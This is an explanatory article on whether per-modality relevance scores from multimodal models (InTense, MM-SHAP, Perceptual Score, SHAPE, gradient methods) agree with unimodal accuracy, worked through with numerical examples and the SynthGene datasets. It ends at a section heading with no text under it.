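# Do relevance scores from multimodal models track unimodal accuracy, and what does agreement between them show?

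## What are the two quantities being compared?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that combines several kinds of input, such as text, sound and images, into one prediction. People who build or depend on such a model often want to know how much each kind of input counted, and various methods give each kind a number, called a relevance score. These scores are hard to check. One common check trains a new model on each kind of input alone, measures how often each of these models is right, and tests whether the inputs that predict best alone also get the highest scores. Although relevance and accuracy sound alike, the check compares an input's relevance in the multimodal model with the accuracy of a different model trained only on that input.

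An emotion classifier might receive a short video of someone speaking and use the speaker's words, voice and face to choose between joy, anger, sadness and calm. Each source can add information. In an example from *Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a runner says "I finally did it." The words tell of an achievement, the voice adds relief, and the picture shows the physical effort.

Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), in *Multimodal Machine Learning*, define a modality broadly, as the way in which something happens or is experienced. For a trained model, the word has the narrower meaning of one kind of input channel. Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, place modalities on a spectrum from raw to abstract, with a sound recording near the raw end and the language extracted from it further along, so words and voice count as two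 modalities even when both come through the same microphone. The model usually receives a modality as a string of measurements. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, worked partly with videos of people giving opinions to a camera, and their model received a list of numbers for each word, acoustic features such as pitch for the voice, and facial movements, head pose and gaze for the face.

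The joint model is the model trained on all the modalities together, and fusion is the step at which it combines what it has computed from each. *A Baseline Multimodal Approach to Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) distinguishes early fusion from late fusion. Early fusion joins the features of all modalities at the input and feeds them to a single model, while late fusion processes each modality separately and combines the predictions, for instance by a weighted average or a vote. Hybrid designs mix the two. The choice affects how easily one can tell what a modality contributed. If the emotion classifier averages three separate predictions, the one from the voice can be read directly. With early fusion, the voice mixes with the words from the first layer on, so the model may contain no number that depends on the voice alone.

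A relevance score is a number meant to reflect how much a modality contributed to a joint model's prediction. It is assigned either by the model itself or by an attribution method, which divides credit for a prediction among the inputs. Unimodal accuracy is the test accuracy of a separate model trained on one modality alone.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

To measure how much the words in video clips matter, a researcher can train a new classifier on the transcripts, without sound or picture. The unimodal accuracy is the share it classifies correctly among clips not used in training.

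The researcher could instead give the trained joint model the real transcript with the voice and face blanked out, and count the correct answers. This also gives an accuracy "from words alone", but it may differ from the unimodal accuracy because the joint model was trained with all three inputs and may perform badly without two of them. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026), which studies images paired with tables of data, reports both kinds of number. The first comes from ordinary unimodal models, and the second is estimated from the joint model by holding one modality of a test case fixed while drawing the other at random 256 times. A related measure that also needs no retraining is in-model accuracy, the accuracy of the part of the joint model's output credited to one modality. In a late-fusion classifier, that could be the accuracy of the prediction from the words before the averaging.

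Another procedure removes the words and keeps everything else. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) replace one modality's content in each test case with that of another, randomly chosen case and measure how far the joint model's accuracy falls. If accuracy does not change, they conclude that the model does not perceive that modality. Accuracy can even rise if the modality was misleading the model. Removing the words shows how much accuracy depends on them when the voice and face are available, whereas blanking out everything else shows how well the model does from the words alone. The two results can differ greatly, because if the voice conveys everything the words do, a model may do well from the words alone and still lose no accuracy without them.

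A modality's relevance score is the share of the output credited to it, whether or not the output is right. In an invented example, the joint model gives a clip a probability of 0.80 for joy. Blanking the words lowers this to 0.50, blanking the voice lowers it to 0.70, and blanking the face raises it to 0.90. The changes, ignoring their direction, are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, so the words get 60% of the credit and the voice and face get 20% each. These shares would be the same if the speaker was actually furious. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) compute their scores on the same principle in *What are You Looking at?*, masking each modality piece by piece and adding up the changes over all outputs and all test cases.

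| Quantity | Model examined | Anything retrained? | Correct labels needed to compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimodal accuracy | A separate model for each modality | Yes, once per modality | Yes |
| Accuracy with the other modalities blanked out | The joint model | No | Yes |
| Accuracy lost when one modality is removed | The joint model | No | Yes |
| Share of output credited to a modality | The joint model | No | No |

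The label column matters because a measure that depends on correct answers can miss a model's use of a modality. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, argue that accuracy lost on removal is a poor measure of how much a model uses a modality, because a model can rely heavily on an image and still get the answer wrong. Accuracy on that case is then zero with the image and most likely zero without it, so the image appears not to count. They also describe a case in which the model is right. A model that judges whether images and captions match is given an image of a dog with a caption about a cat. It compares the two and correctly reports a mismatch. Without the image it will report a mismatch again, so the image's measured importance is zero, although the first judgement depended on it.

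The loss of accuracy and the share of output are both meant to measure reliance, which is how much the joint model's output changes when the content of a modality changes. The loss of accuracy reflects only changes that make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If the probability of joy drops from 0.80 to 0.50, joy may still be the top answer, in which case the drop affects the share but not the accuracy. Relevance scores in the literature come in both forms, so "the relevance score of the voice" is ambiguous unless we know how it was computed.

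A relevance score also requires a reference input, the content that replaces a missing modality. Parcalabescu and Frank replace words with a placeholder mask token and set image pixels to zero. Gat and colleagues use real content from another case. This content looks like ordinary data, but it may contradict the rest of the input, as when a cheerful transcript is paired with an angry face. When every modality is missing, *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. It doesn't run the model on zeros because the model's answer would then depend on accidents of training, such as the initial weights.

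### What was available and what the model took

If two teams train joint models on the same clips, one model may end up depending almost entirely on the words and the other on the face. The unimodal accuracies are the same for both teams because they are calculated without the joint models. The other three quantities would differ between the teams because each comes from running a particular trained model on altered inputs.

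Unimodal accuracy depends on both the data and the learning procedure, since a weak face-reading network will score badly on faces that a better one could read. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, describe the ideal case. If the predictor were the best possible one and were scored by cross-entropy (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) instead of accuracy, its improvement over guessing without any input would equal the mutual information between the modality and the answer, a standard measure of how much one tells you about the other. Real unimodal models fall short of that by an unknown amount, so although high accuracy proves that the modality carries information about the answer, low accuracy is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

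A joint model does not necessarily use all the information available to it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that attribution reflects what a model has learned for its task, and that standard learning theory gives no assurance that a trained model uses every relevant input in proportion to its usefulness. The model may underfit and overlook some inputs, or leave an informative input unused because another supplies the same information. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth" for an explanation. The first is the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. The second is the features that actually influence the model's prediction, even if the model has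 learned a spurious pattern. Unimodal accuracy bears on the first, while a relevance score is supposed to capture the second. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, formally set out further senses of "importance".

### Interaction, redundancy and the Shapley value

Credit is hard to divide among modalities when their contributions depend on each other, as they often do. For example, "Great, another meeting" said in a flat voice is sarcastic, but neither the transcript nor the tone is enough to show it. An interaction is an effect on the output that depends on two or more modalities together and cannot be split into a sum of separate effects. Liang and colleagues distinguish interactions, which arise only when something processes the modalities together, from connections, which exist in the data, such as the tendency of smiles to accompany cheerful words.

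Redundancy is information about the answer that two or more modalities share. For example, when a speaker shouts "I'm furious", both the words and the tone convey anger. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) distinguishes redundancy from unique information, which only one modality carries, and from synergy, which is information that emerges only when both modalities are present. Redundancy makes it unclear which modality should get credit for the answer, because either would have been enough on its own.

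Many relevance scores use the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Players join the group one at a time. A player's marginal contribution is how much the winnings rise when that player joins, and the Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders of joining. For relevance scores, the players are modalities or smaller pieces of input, such as single words and image patches.

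The sum is shorter with two players, so this example leaves out the face and uses only the words and the voice. It assumes that the four emotions are equally common, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The joint model reaches 55% accuracy with only the words, 40% with only the voice and 75% with both.

- If the words join first, they raise accuracy from 25% to 55%, a gain of 30 points. If they join second, they raise it from 40% to 75%, a gain of 35. Their Shapley value is the average, 32.5 points.
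- The voice gains 15 points by joining first and 20 by joining second, so its Shapley value is 17.5.

The two values add up to 50 points, the difference in accuracy between guessing and the full model. The values always add up to this difference, which is one reason the rule is popular. Hu and colleagues divide the values by the full model's accuracy and also report a cooperation score for the interaction, which is the accuracy with both modalities, minus the accuracy with each alone, plus the accuracy with neither. Here that is 75 − 55 − 40 + 25, or 5 points.

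Now suppose the voice mostly repeats what the words convey, and the model reaches only 60% with both. Accuracy with each modality alone is unchanged, but the words now add 30 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, and the voice adds 15 or 5. The Shapley values fall to 25 and 10, and the cooperation score becomes −10. A negative score usually indicates redundancy, though a ceiling on accuracy can also produce one. The words' share of the total gain rises from 65% to about 71%, even though unimodal accuracy is the same.

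In this two-player game, a modality's Shapley value is the average of two numbers from the table. The first is the joint model's accuracy with the other modality blanked out, minus the accuracy of guessing. The second is the accuracy the joint model loses when the modality itself is blanked out. Both come from the joint model because its accuracy is the payoff. Parcalabescu and Frank use the model's output as the payoff, which removes the need for labels, and report each modality's share of the total credit. *MSCR* (2026) similarly avoids labels when it separates the effects of single modalities from those of their interactions. Chandy and colleagues train a new predictor for every subset of modalities, so their payoff for the words alone comes from a unimodal model, and the resulting values describe the data and the learning algorithm. The formula is the same in all these cases, so a reader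 cannot tell from the name "Shapley value" which model it concerns.

### Why anyone compares them

People can label the clips to test the emotion classifier's predictions, but nobody can label how much the classifier used the voice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) identifies this as the difference between evaluating explanations and evaluating predictions. Cai and colleagues call it a paradox: people want explanations because they lack precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, but they need that knowledge to judge an explanation. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) write that current evaluation frameworks either compare an explanation with an ideal one or test whether the model is sensitive to the inputs marked as important, and that both approaches have limits. An ideal explanation is seldom available outside artificial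 data that researchers have designed so they can work out the right attribution.

Unimodal accuracy can be measured wherever there are labelled examples, with one extra training run per modality. It doesn't depend on the relevance method being tested, so it seems to offer an independent check. Varshneya and colleagues used it to check InTense, a model that produces its own relevance scores. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (2025) reports a related check on emotion data. It tracks each modality's contribution score and accuracy through training, on the view that "a modality's assigned contribution should correlate with its marginal value".

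Using unimodal accuracy in place of the missing ground truth assumes that the trained joint model relies on modalities that predict well alone. There is some reason to expect this, because training favors whatever reduces the model's errors, but a particular model may not have turned out that way.

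## How are relevance scores for whole modalities computed?

Researchers compute one relevance score per modality from a joint model in four main ways. They can take it from the weights the model uses to combine modalities, mask pieces of the input and divide the output among them, measure how much accuracy falls without a modality, or trace the output back through the network with gradients and related techniques. The scores measure different things, and some are calculated from accuracy, though they often look alike because most are percentages.

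### Weights learned in training

InTense, the model that Varshneya and colleagues checked against unimodal accuracy, produces its scores as part of training. A separate subnetwork for each modality turns the raw input into a list of numbers, and a fusion layer combines the lists. In the simplest version the fusion layer only adds:

s = √β₁ ⟨w₁, f₁⟩ + √β₂ ⟨w₂, f₂⟩ + … + b

Here fₘ is the list of numbers that the subnetwork for modality m computes, wₘ is a list of weights of the same length, and ⟨wₘ, fₘ⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The constant b shifts the total. When there are two classes, the sign of s determines which one the model predicts. The nonnegative number βₘ scales the contribution of modality m, so it is a natural candidate for a relevance score.

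Training minimises the prediction error on labelled examples plus a penalty equal to a constant Λ times the sum of all squared weights. The β values must also satisfy Σβₘᵖ ≤ 1 for a chosen p ≥ 1. Without this limit, training could keep raising β and shrinking the weights, which would leave the predictions unchanged while reducing the penalty on those weights towards zero.

Optimising under such a constraint is awkward, and the paper's first theorem removes the need for it. The trick is to merge each β with its weights by writing vₘ = √βₘ wₘ. The predictions then depend only on the merged weights vₘ, and β appears nowhere except in the penalty, which for the fusion layer becomes Λ times the sum of ‖vₘ‖²/βₘ. (The norm ‖vₘ‖ is the length of the list vₘ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) For any given merged weights, the β values that make this penalty smallest are

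βₘ = ‖vₘ‖^(2/(p+1)) / (Σₖ ‖vₖ‖^(2p/(p+1)))^(1/p)

So one can train the merged weights directly and work out β afterwards. Varshneya and colleagues set p = 1 in all their experiments, and the formula then reduces to

βₘ = ‖vₘ‖ / Σₖ ‖vₖ‖

which is the modality's share of the total weight norm. If the merged weights for words, voice and face have norms of 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the scores are 60%, 30% and 10%. With these scores the penalty is 9/0.6 + 2.25/0.3 + 0.25/0.1 = 25 (times Λ), the square of the summed norms, while equal scores of one third would bring it to 34.5.

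The scores depend on p as well as on the weights. With p = 3, the same three norms would give the words only about 47% of the total β. Varshneya and colleagues use the name "relevance score" for both β and √β, which give different ratios. At p = 1, the words count six times as much as the face by β, but only about 2.4 times as much by √β. The scores they publish for real datasets add up to roughly 1, as β does.

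A weight norm is only comparable across modalities if the numbers it multiplies are on the same scale. Suppose the voice subnetwork puts out values ten times as large as before and its fusion weights shrink to a tenth. Every prediction stays the same, but the norm for the voice drops from 1.5 to 0.15 and its score from 30% to about 4%. Varshneya and colleagues saw misleading scores of this kind in early experiments, when the network produced high activations for some modalities. Their remedy is vector-wise batch normalisation. For each small batch of training examples, it replaces fₘ by

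(fₘ − μₘ) / σₘ

where μₘ is the average list over the batch and σₘ² is the average squared length of fₘ − μₘ. Standard batch normalisation rescales each entry of the list separately and then lets the network learn a new scale and shift. The vector-wise version divides the whole list by a single number and leaves out the learned rescaling, so every modality enters the fusion layer with the same average squared length.

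This corrects for scale, but the norm is still only an upper limit on a modality's influence. After normalisation, the contribution of modality m varies from case to case with a standard deviation of at most ‖vₘ‖, and it reaches that limit only if all the variation in the features lies along the direction of the weights. If the features vary equally in 100 unrelated directions, the standard deviation is a tenth of ‖vₘ‖, so the modality needs ten times the weight norm to have the same effect on the output as one that reaches the limit. This matters in practice when subnetworks differ in size. For CMU-MOSI, a collection of opinion videos, the paper's three subnetworks output 64, 64 and 768 numbers. The largest may well have learned features that vary in only a few directions, but the normalisation does not guarantee it.

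Computing these scores requires no altered inputs or retraining. Correct labels affect them only through the weights learned in training. The method uses no explicit reference input, but centring makes the batch average an implicit one, because a modality whose features equal that average adds nothing to s. The method produces one set of scores for the whole model rather than a set for each clip.

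Such scores are appealing because they are part of the model itself. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026), which also predicts with a weighted sum over branches for single modalities, pairs and the full set, cites the argument that in high-stakes decisions an explanation should be part of the prediction rather than an approximation to it. That is a good reason to prefer learned weights to a rough surrogate. But a large weight doesn't always mean a large influence, because a branch whose output hardly varies has little effect on the decision.

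### Scores for interactions, and why they come out too high

A weighted sum cannot represent sarcasm that depends on a clash between words and tone. InTense therefore also combines modalities by taking the tensor product of their lists, which is the table of all products of one entry from each list. To limit the size of these tables, Varshneya and colleagues first shorten each list. In the best settings for their video datasets, each list has eight numbers, so two modalities give 64 products and three give 512. InTense then treats each table as another modality, with its own weights and β, and the theorem gives a score for the interaction in the same way as for the voice or the face.

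Without a correction, the interaction scores come out far too high. Suppose the true rule is three times some feature of the words plus four times some feature of the voice, with no interaction. The subnetworks have more entries than they need, so each can set a spare entry to the constant 1. The table of products then contains both features, each multiplied by 1, and the model can compute the whole rule from the table alone. This also lowers the penalty. At p = 1, separate weights have norms of 3 and 4 and a penalty of (3 + 4)² = 49, while putting both weights in the table gives a norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and a penalty of 25. Training therefore tends to move the weight into the interaction, and the scores then attribute the whole rule to an interaction it doesn't contain. Varshneya and colleagues call this higher-order interaction bias and report that trained networks typically show it.

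For two modalities, the solution is to normalise each list before multiplying, then normalise the product. Centring turns any constant entry into zero, so the constant 1 can no longer be an entry. Three modalities need more than this, because entries from two of them can multiply to a constant. Suppose f₂ and f₃ are the same fair coin flip, worth +1 or −1. Each averages zero and passes the normalisation, but their product is always 1, so the three-way product f₁f₂f₃ equals f₁.

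The general procedure, iterative batch normalisation, subtracts these hidden lower-order parts before rescaling. For three modalities whose features already average zero, and writing E for the average, the centred product is

f₁f₂f₃ − E(f₁f₂)f₃ − E(f₁f₃)f₂ − E(f₂f₃)f₁ − E(f₁f₂f₃)

In the coin example, E(f₂f₃) is 1 and the other averages are zero, so the remainder is f₁ − f₁ = 0 and the false interaction disappears. Without this step, the three-way product received most of the score on artificial data with a known two-way interaction.

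Their second theorem states the guarantee in general form. In the centred product for a set of modalities, the total multiplier on the features of any smaller subset has an average of zero. Varshneya and colleagues conclude that a higher-order product cannot reproduce a lower-order one, but it can when modalities carry the same signal. Suppose words and voice both carry a signal worth 2 in a fifth of cases and −0.5 in the rest, with average 0 and variance 1. Their product is 4 or 0.25, with an average of 1. Centring makes it 3 or −0.75, which is 1.5 times the original signal, and rescaling then gives the original signal. The theorem still holds, although the interaction term is a copy of a single modality. At p = 1 the fusion layer's penalty is the same whether the weight is on the words, the voice or their product, so the data do not determine how the score divides among them.

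### Shapley values over pieces of the input

MM-SHAP, the method of Parcalabescu and Frank, works on models without a specially built fusion layer, because it uses only inputs and outputs. It cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and the image into patches, and treats all n pieces as players in one game. For any set S of pieces left visible, val(S) is the model's output with every other piece masked, for instance the probability that a caption matches an image. The Shapley value of piece j is

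φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j, |S| is the number of pieces in S, and the factorials weight each set by how often it comes before j in a random order of joining. (Parcalabescu and Frank print the weight without a factor of 1/n, which cancels in the final ratio.) They then add up the absolute values within each modality and take shares:

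T-SHAP = Σ|φⱼ| over text tokens / Σ|φⱼ| over all pieces

The image's share, V-SHAP, is the remainder. Both exist for every single prediction, and averaging over a dataset gives a score for the model.

An exact calculation is infeasible for inputs of ordinary length. With 16 tokens and 16 patches, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) sets to try. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sample 2n + 1 sets at random, where n is the total number of tokens and patches, so this example would use 65. The resulting values are estimates, and their errors do not cancel when the absolute values are added.

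Parcalabescu and Frank drop the signs because they want to measure whether the model uses a piece of the input, whichever way it pushes the output. Dropping them can reverse which modality ranks higher. Suppose three words have values of +0.30, −0.25 and +0.05, and two image patches have +0.10 each. The signed totals are 0.10 for the text and 0.20 for the image, so the image contributes twice as much. The absolute totals are 0.60 for the text and 0.20 for the image, so T-SHAP is 75%. A user who wants to know what moved the output to its final value needs the signed totals, because T-SHAP measures how strongly the pieces in each modality affect the output, regardless of direction.

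A modality's score also depends on how many pieces it is split into, which is why MM-SHAP cuts the image into more and smaller patches when the text is longer. Consider a model that reports a match only if every piece is visible. All pieces are equally necessary, so they get equal Shapley values. If the text has 16 tokens and the image is a single piece, the text gets 16/17 of the credit, or 94%. If the image is split into 16 patches instead, each modality gets half, even though the model is the same.

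MM-SHAP keeps the trained model fixed and doesn't need correct labels. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses whole modalities as the players, which avoids the problem of how to divide each modality into parts. It compares the input with counterfactual alternatives and reports the interaction between modalities as a third term.

### Scores based on lost accuracy

Accuracy-based scores also keep the model fixed, but they count correct answers. Gat and colleagues define the Perceptual Score of modality m as

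P(m) = [Acc(all) − Acc(all but m)] / Z

Acc(all but m) is the model's accuracy when each case's modality m is replaced with that of a randomly chosen other case, averaged over several draws. Dividing by Z makes scores comparable. Z can be either the model's own accuracy or the largest possible accuracy gain over always guessing the most common class, which is 1 minus the accuracy of that guess.

In their results, LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, was right on 68.97% of the questions in a standard test. Its accuracy fell to 36.46% with the images swapped and 27.41% with the questions swapped, losses of 32.51 and 41.56 points. Together the losses come to 74 points, more than the model's original accuracy, because answering most questions about an image requires both the question and the image. Swapping either one destroys the interaction between them, and the score counts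 the full resulting loss for both modalities.

The choice of divisor can change which model appears to use the image more. LMH, a less accurate model designed to depend less on superficial patterns in the questions, lost 26.43 points from its accuracy of 54.33% when the images were swapped. Dividing by the largest possible gain gives LXMERT the higher image score, 47.4% to LMH's 38.5%, but dividing by each model's own accuracy puts LMH slightly ahead, 48.6% to 47.2%. Gat and colleagues recommend looking at both scores, since the first mixes perception with skill at the task.

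When the replacement is real content from another example, the score also depends on which example is used. Hu and colleagues separate swaps within the same class from swaps between classes. One of their datasets consists of tweets with pictures, which a model must classify as positive, negative or neutral. An early-fusion model lost no accuracy when a tweet's text was replaced with that of another tweet of the same sentiment, but lost 97% of its accuracy when the text came from a different class. Random swaps reduced accuracy by 65%, almost exactly what one would expect if the three classes were equally common and a third of the swaps therefore stayed within the same class. A random swap removes the text's information in some cases and is harmless in others, and the Perceptual Score averages over both.

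Hu and colleagues' own measure, SHAPE, uses blanks instead. With V for the joint model's accuracy, its scaled Shapley value for the first of two modalities is

S₁ = [V(1,2) − V(0,2) + V(1,0) − V(0,0)] / (2 V(1,2))

where 0 marks an absent modality. With three modalities there are four differences to average. The gain from adding modality 1 to both others and the gain from adding it to neither have weight 1/3 each, and the gains from adding it to just one other have weight 1/6 each.

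When there are only two modalities, the Perceptual Score exceeds the Shapley value by half the cooperation score, the measure of interaction from the worked example with words and voice, because it keeps only the difference V(1,2) − V(0,2). Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that their Shapley-based score, SHAPE, and the Perceptual Score measure the same contribution in this case. Their results for SNLI show the difference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For the early-fusion model, the SHAPE scores are 21.3 for the premise and 38.3 for the hypothesis, and the Perceptual Scores are 42.9 and 59.8, all as percentages of the model's accuracy. Both Perceptual Scores are higher by about 21.6, and half the cooperation score is 21.3.

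*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) argues that a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal whether a modality is informative in itself or matters only in combination with another. For example, a premise gives almost no information about the answer without the hypothesis, yet both methods give it substantial credit. The paper proposes decomposing the information in the model's internal representations into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, which also requires no retraining.

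A few similar-looking methods do not hold the trained model fixed. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (2026) defines the influence of, say, one training clip's soundtrack as the change in test loss when that soundtrack is missing from the training data. This score concerns what the model learned from an example, not how much the finished model depends on sound when it classifies a new clip.

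### Gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input number estimates that number's contribution to the output, and the estimate is exact if the model is linear with no constant term. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every input number, so this method takes much less computation than trying out masks.

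The difficulty is getting from thousands of such products to one figure per modality. Pixel values and word representations are on different scales, so Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, do not compare raw inputs. They take the gradients at the point where each modality's encoder, the subnetwork that processes it, hands over its list of numbers eₘ to the fusion layers:

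aₘ = (∂ max f / ∂eₘ) ⊙ eₘ

where max f is the model's highest class output and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The length ‖aₘ‖ is the modality's attribution, and dividing by the sum over modalities turns it into a share. No correct label enters, as the calculation uses whichever class the model prefers. The implicit reference is a list of zeros. The score treats the encoders as black boxes, so it describes how the later layers use what an encoder delivers and says nothing about how much of the original sound or image survived the encoder.

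The formula pools each modality's attributions by taking their Euclidean norm, but other methods are just as defensible, and the choice affects the result. If one encoder outputs 768 numbers and another 64, and every entry has the same attribution, the larger modality gets 92% of the credit with a sum, 78% with the Euclidean norm and 50% with an average. Normalising the shares afterwards can't correct this, because the pooled scores already include the effect of size.

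Yerramilli and colleagues then used their score as a training target, adding a penalty that pushed the fusion layers and classifier towards equal shares for each modality. In a model that classifies videos by sound and picture, this changed the shares from 74% audio and 26% video to 50% each, while accuracy went from 42.2% to 42.0%. The model may have learned to rely equally on sound and picture with little or no loss of accuracy. The later layers may instead have equalised the gradients without using the picture much more, and we can't tell which happened from accuracy alone.

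*MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses gradients, Shapley values and local approximations to weight individual words or image regions. It doesn't pool these weights into a score for each modality, so users have to judge a modality's relevance from the pattern. It also tests for interactions by differentiating the model's output first with respect to a word and then with respect to a pixel. The result is zero if the output is the sum of a function of the text and a function of the image, so a nonzero result means that the text and image interact. In one example, differentiating with respect to the word "birds" in a caption and then the pixels highlighted the birds in the image.

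Relevance propagation also goes through the network but uses rules for each layer instead of the plain gradient. It works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, usually so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. The theory behind it approximates each layer by a linear function around a reference point. This leaves a constant term, or bias, that the user must either divide among the inputs or set aside.

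Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, turn this idea around and carry the modalities forwards. They study driving systems that detect vehicles from cameras and radar. The method first runs the model on the complete input and records, for every activation function, the ratio of its output to its input. For normalisation layers that compute their statistics afresh from each input, it stores the variance. It then runs the model again with these recorded values in place of the original operations. All the layers it treats this way are now linear, so the camera signal, the radar signal and the constants can pass through separately, with zeros standing in for whatever is absent, and the three results add up exactly to the original output:

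F(camera, radar) = h(camera) + h(radar) + h(bias)

A sensor's term in an exact sum can differ from the effect of removing that sensor. For example, a neuron might pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero. If it receives 2 from the camera, −1.5 from the radar and 0.5 as a constant, the total is 1, the recorded ratio of output to total is 1, and the three contributions pass through unchanged. If the radar instead sends −3, the total is −0.5, the output and the recorded ratio are both 0, and all three contributions become zero. Removing the radar would raise the output to 2.5, yet the radar's contribution is zero because the recorded ratio itself depends on both sensors.

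Park and colleagues note that the bias term contains interactions as well as true constants, and that it can have some ability to detect vehicles on its own. They also found that attention, the operation transformer models use to relate parts of the input to each other, produces products of camera and radar signals that their method cannot fully assign to either. However, the method needs only two passes through the model regardless of the number of sensors, while a Shapley calculation over M modalities needs 2ᴹ. Like the gradient methods, it needs no correct labels. It produces a map for each sensor of where that sensor's signal indicates vehicles, so a single relevance score would again require a decision about pooling.

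### How much accuracy is already in the score

If the training labels were randomly shuffled, neither the multimodal model nor any unimodal model would do better than guessing. MM-SHAP and the gradient method would still give shares that add up to 100%, because the model's output would still change when parts of the input change. A share of 60% is therefore compatible with any accuracy. If the scores do follow unimodal accuracy, this is due to the trained model and its data, since the formula does not guarantee it.

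InTense's scores depend more directly on the labels. Its penalty keeps a modality's weights near zero unless they reduce training error enough to offset the penalty. The score therefore reflects how much the modality helped in training beyond what the other modalities supplied. This can differ from the modality's accuracy on its own, but both depend on the information the modality carries about the labels.

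Accuracy-based scores are even closer to unimodal accuracy because both count right answers on labelled test cases, so mislabelled clips tend to reduce both. SHAPE includes a term similar to unimodal accuracy, V(1,0) − V(0,0). This term would equal unimodal accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing if the joint model did as well with the other modality blanked out as a separately trained model does with a single modality. Its weight in the Shapley value is 1/n for n modalities. The Perceptual Score has no such term, because it always leaves the other modalities in place.

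A modality's relevance score can differ widely from its unimodal accuracy, even when the score is computed from accuracy. *Merit* (2026) reports accuracy-based Shapley credits for a system that decodes a person's attention from EEG (electrical recordings of the brain), gaze and three other inputs. A reference model with EEG alone was right 47.9% of the time, 19.1 points above its baseline without any input. One of the joint models reached 71.5%, 45.5 points above its own baseline, and EEG received 10.4 of those points. EEG's credit may be smaller because the other inputs supplied some of the same information, or because the joint model learned less from the EEG than the reference model did.

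## How closely have relevance scores followed unimodal accuracy in direct tests?

Varshneya and colleagues compared InTense's relevance score for each modality with that modality's unimodal accuracy, on artificial sequences and four video datasets. In every comparison, the modality with the highest unimodal accuracy got the highest relevance score. The scores match the accuracies much less closely in size than in order, and the video tests are so few and so alike that a method that always scored text highest would have passed them too.

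### Artificial sequences

SynthGene is an artificial dataset of 10,000 examples, half in each of two classes. Each example has ten modalities, each a string of 100 letters drawn at random from A, C, G and T. Varshneya and colleagues planted a seven-letter marker in some of the strings, using a different marker for each class. They planted it in the second modality in 20% of examples, in the fourth in 30% and in the seventh in 50%. They planted no markers in the other seven modalities.

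This design makes it possible to work out how accurate a unimodal model could be. A classifier that sees one modality knows the class if the marker is there and has to guess if it isn't. If the marker appears at rate p, the best possible accuracy is

p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

which gives 60%, 65% and 75% for the three informative modalities and 50% for the rest. (A particular seven-letter string also turns up by accident in about 0.6% of the random strings, which is too rare to matter.)

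InTense's scores rose with the marker rate and were very low for the seven empty modalities, where the unimodal models did no better than guessing. Varshneya and colleagues describe the correlation between scores and accuracies as high.

A high correlation is easy to get on these data because seven of the ten points are clustered in one corner. A method that assigns no relevance to the empty modalities and a third to each of the others does not distinguish a 20% marker rate from a 50% one, yet its scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the ideal accuracies. A method that ranks the informative modalities exactly backwards, with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, still gets 0.68, which is significant at the usual 5% level for ten points. Its rank correlation is even higher, at 0.93, if the empty modalities tie for last place on both measures.

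So the correlation mostly shows that InTense can distinguish signal from noise, which any useful method must do. As finer evidence, InTense also put the three informative modalities in the right order, which a random ordering would do one time in six.

SynthGene also makes relevance scores more likely to agree with unimodal accuracy, because its markers are planted independently and no modality changes the meaning of another. The best possible joint model would be right 86% of the time, because all three markers are missing in 28% of examples and it would guess half of those correctly. The Shapley rule splits its gain over guessing into shares of 18%, 28% and 53% for the three modalities. Their unimodal gains of 10, 15 and 25 points give similar shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. An accurate relevance method would therefore agree closely with unimodal accuracy on SynthGene, provided that the joint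 model had learned the task well.

Varshneya and colleagues built a second dataset, SynthGene-Tri, in which the label depends on an interaction between the first two of its three modalities. The label is 1 if exactly one of those two contains a marker, and 0 if both or neither do, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The marker itself doesn't identify the class, and the third modality doesn't affect the label.

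InTense correctly gave a high score only to the interaction between the first two modalities. MultiRoute, an earlier method that scores each modality and combination by comparing its representation with a learned vector for each class, gave most of its score to the combination of all three, even though the third modality is useless.

Unimodal accuracy could not have revealed MultiRoute's mistake. If the first two modalities each contain the marker half the time, no unimodal model can beat 50% on any of the three modalities, including the two that determine the label.

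### Four collections of video clips

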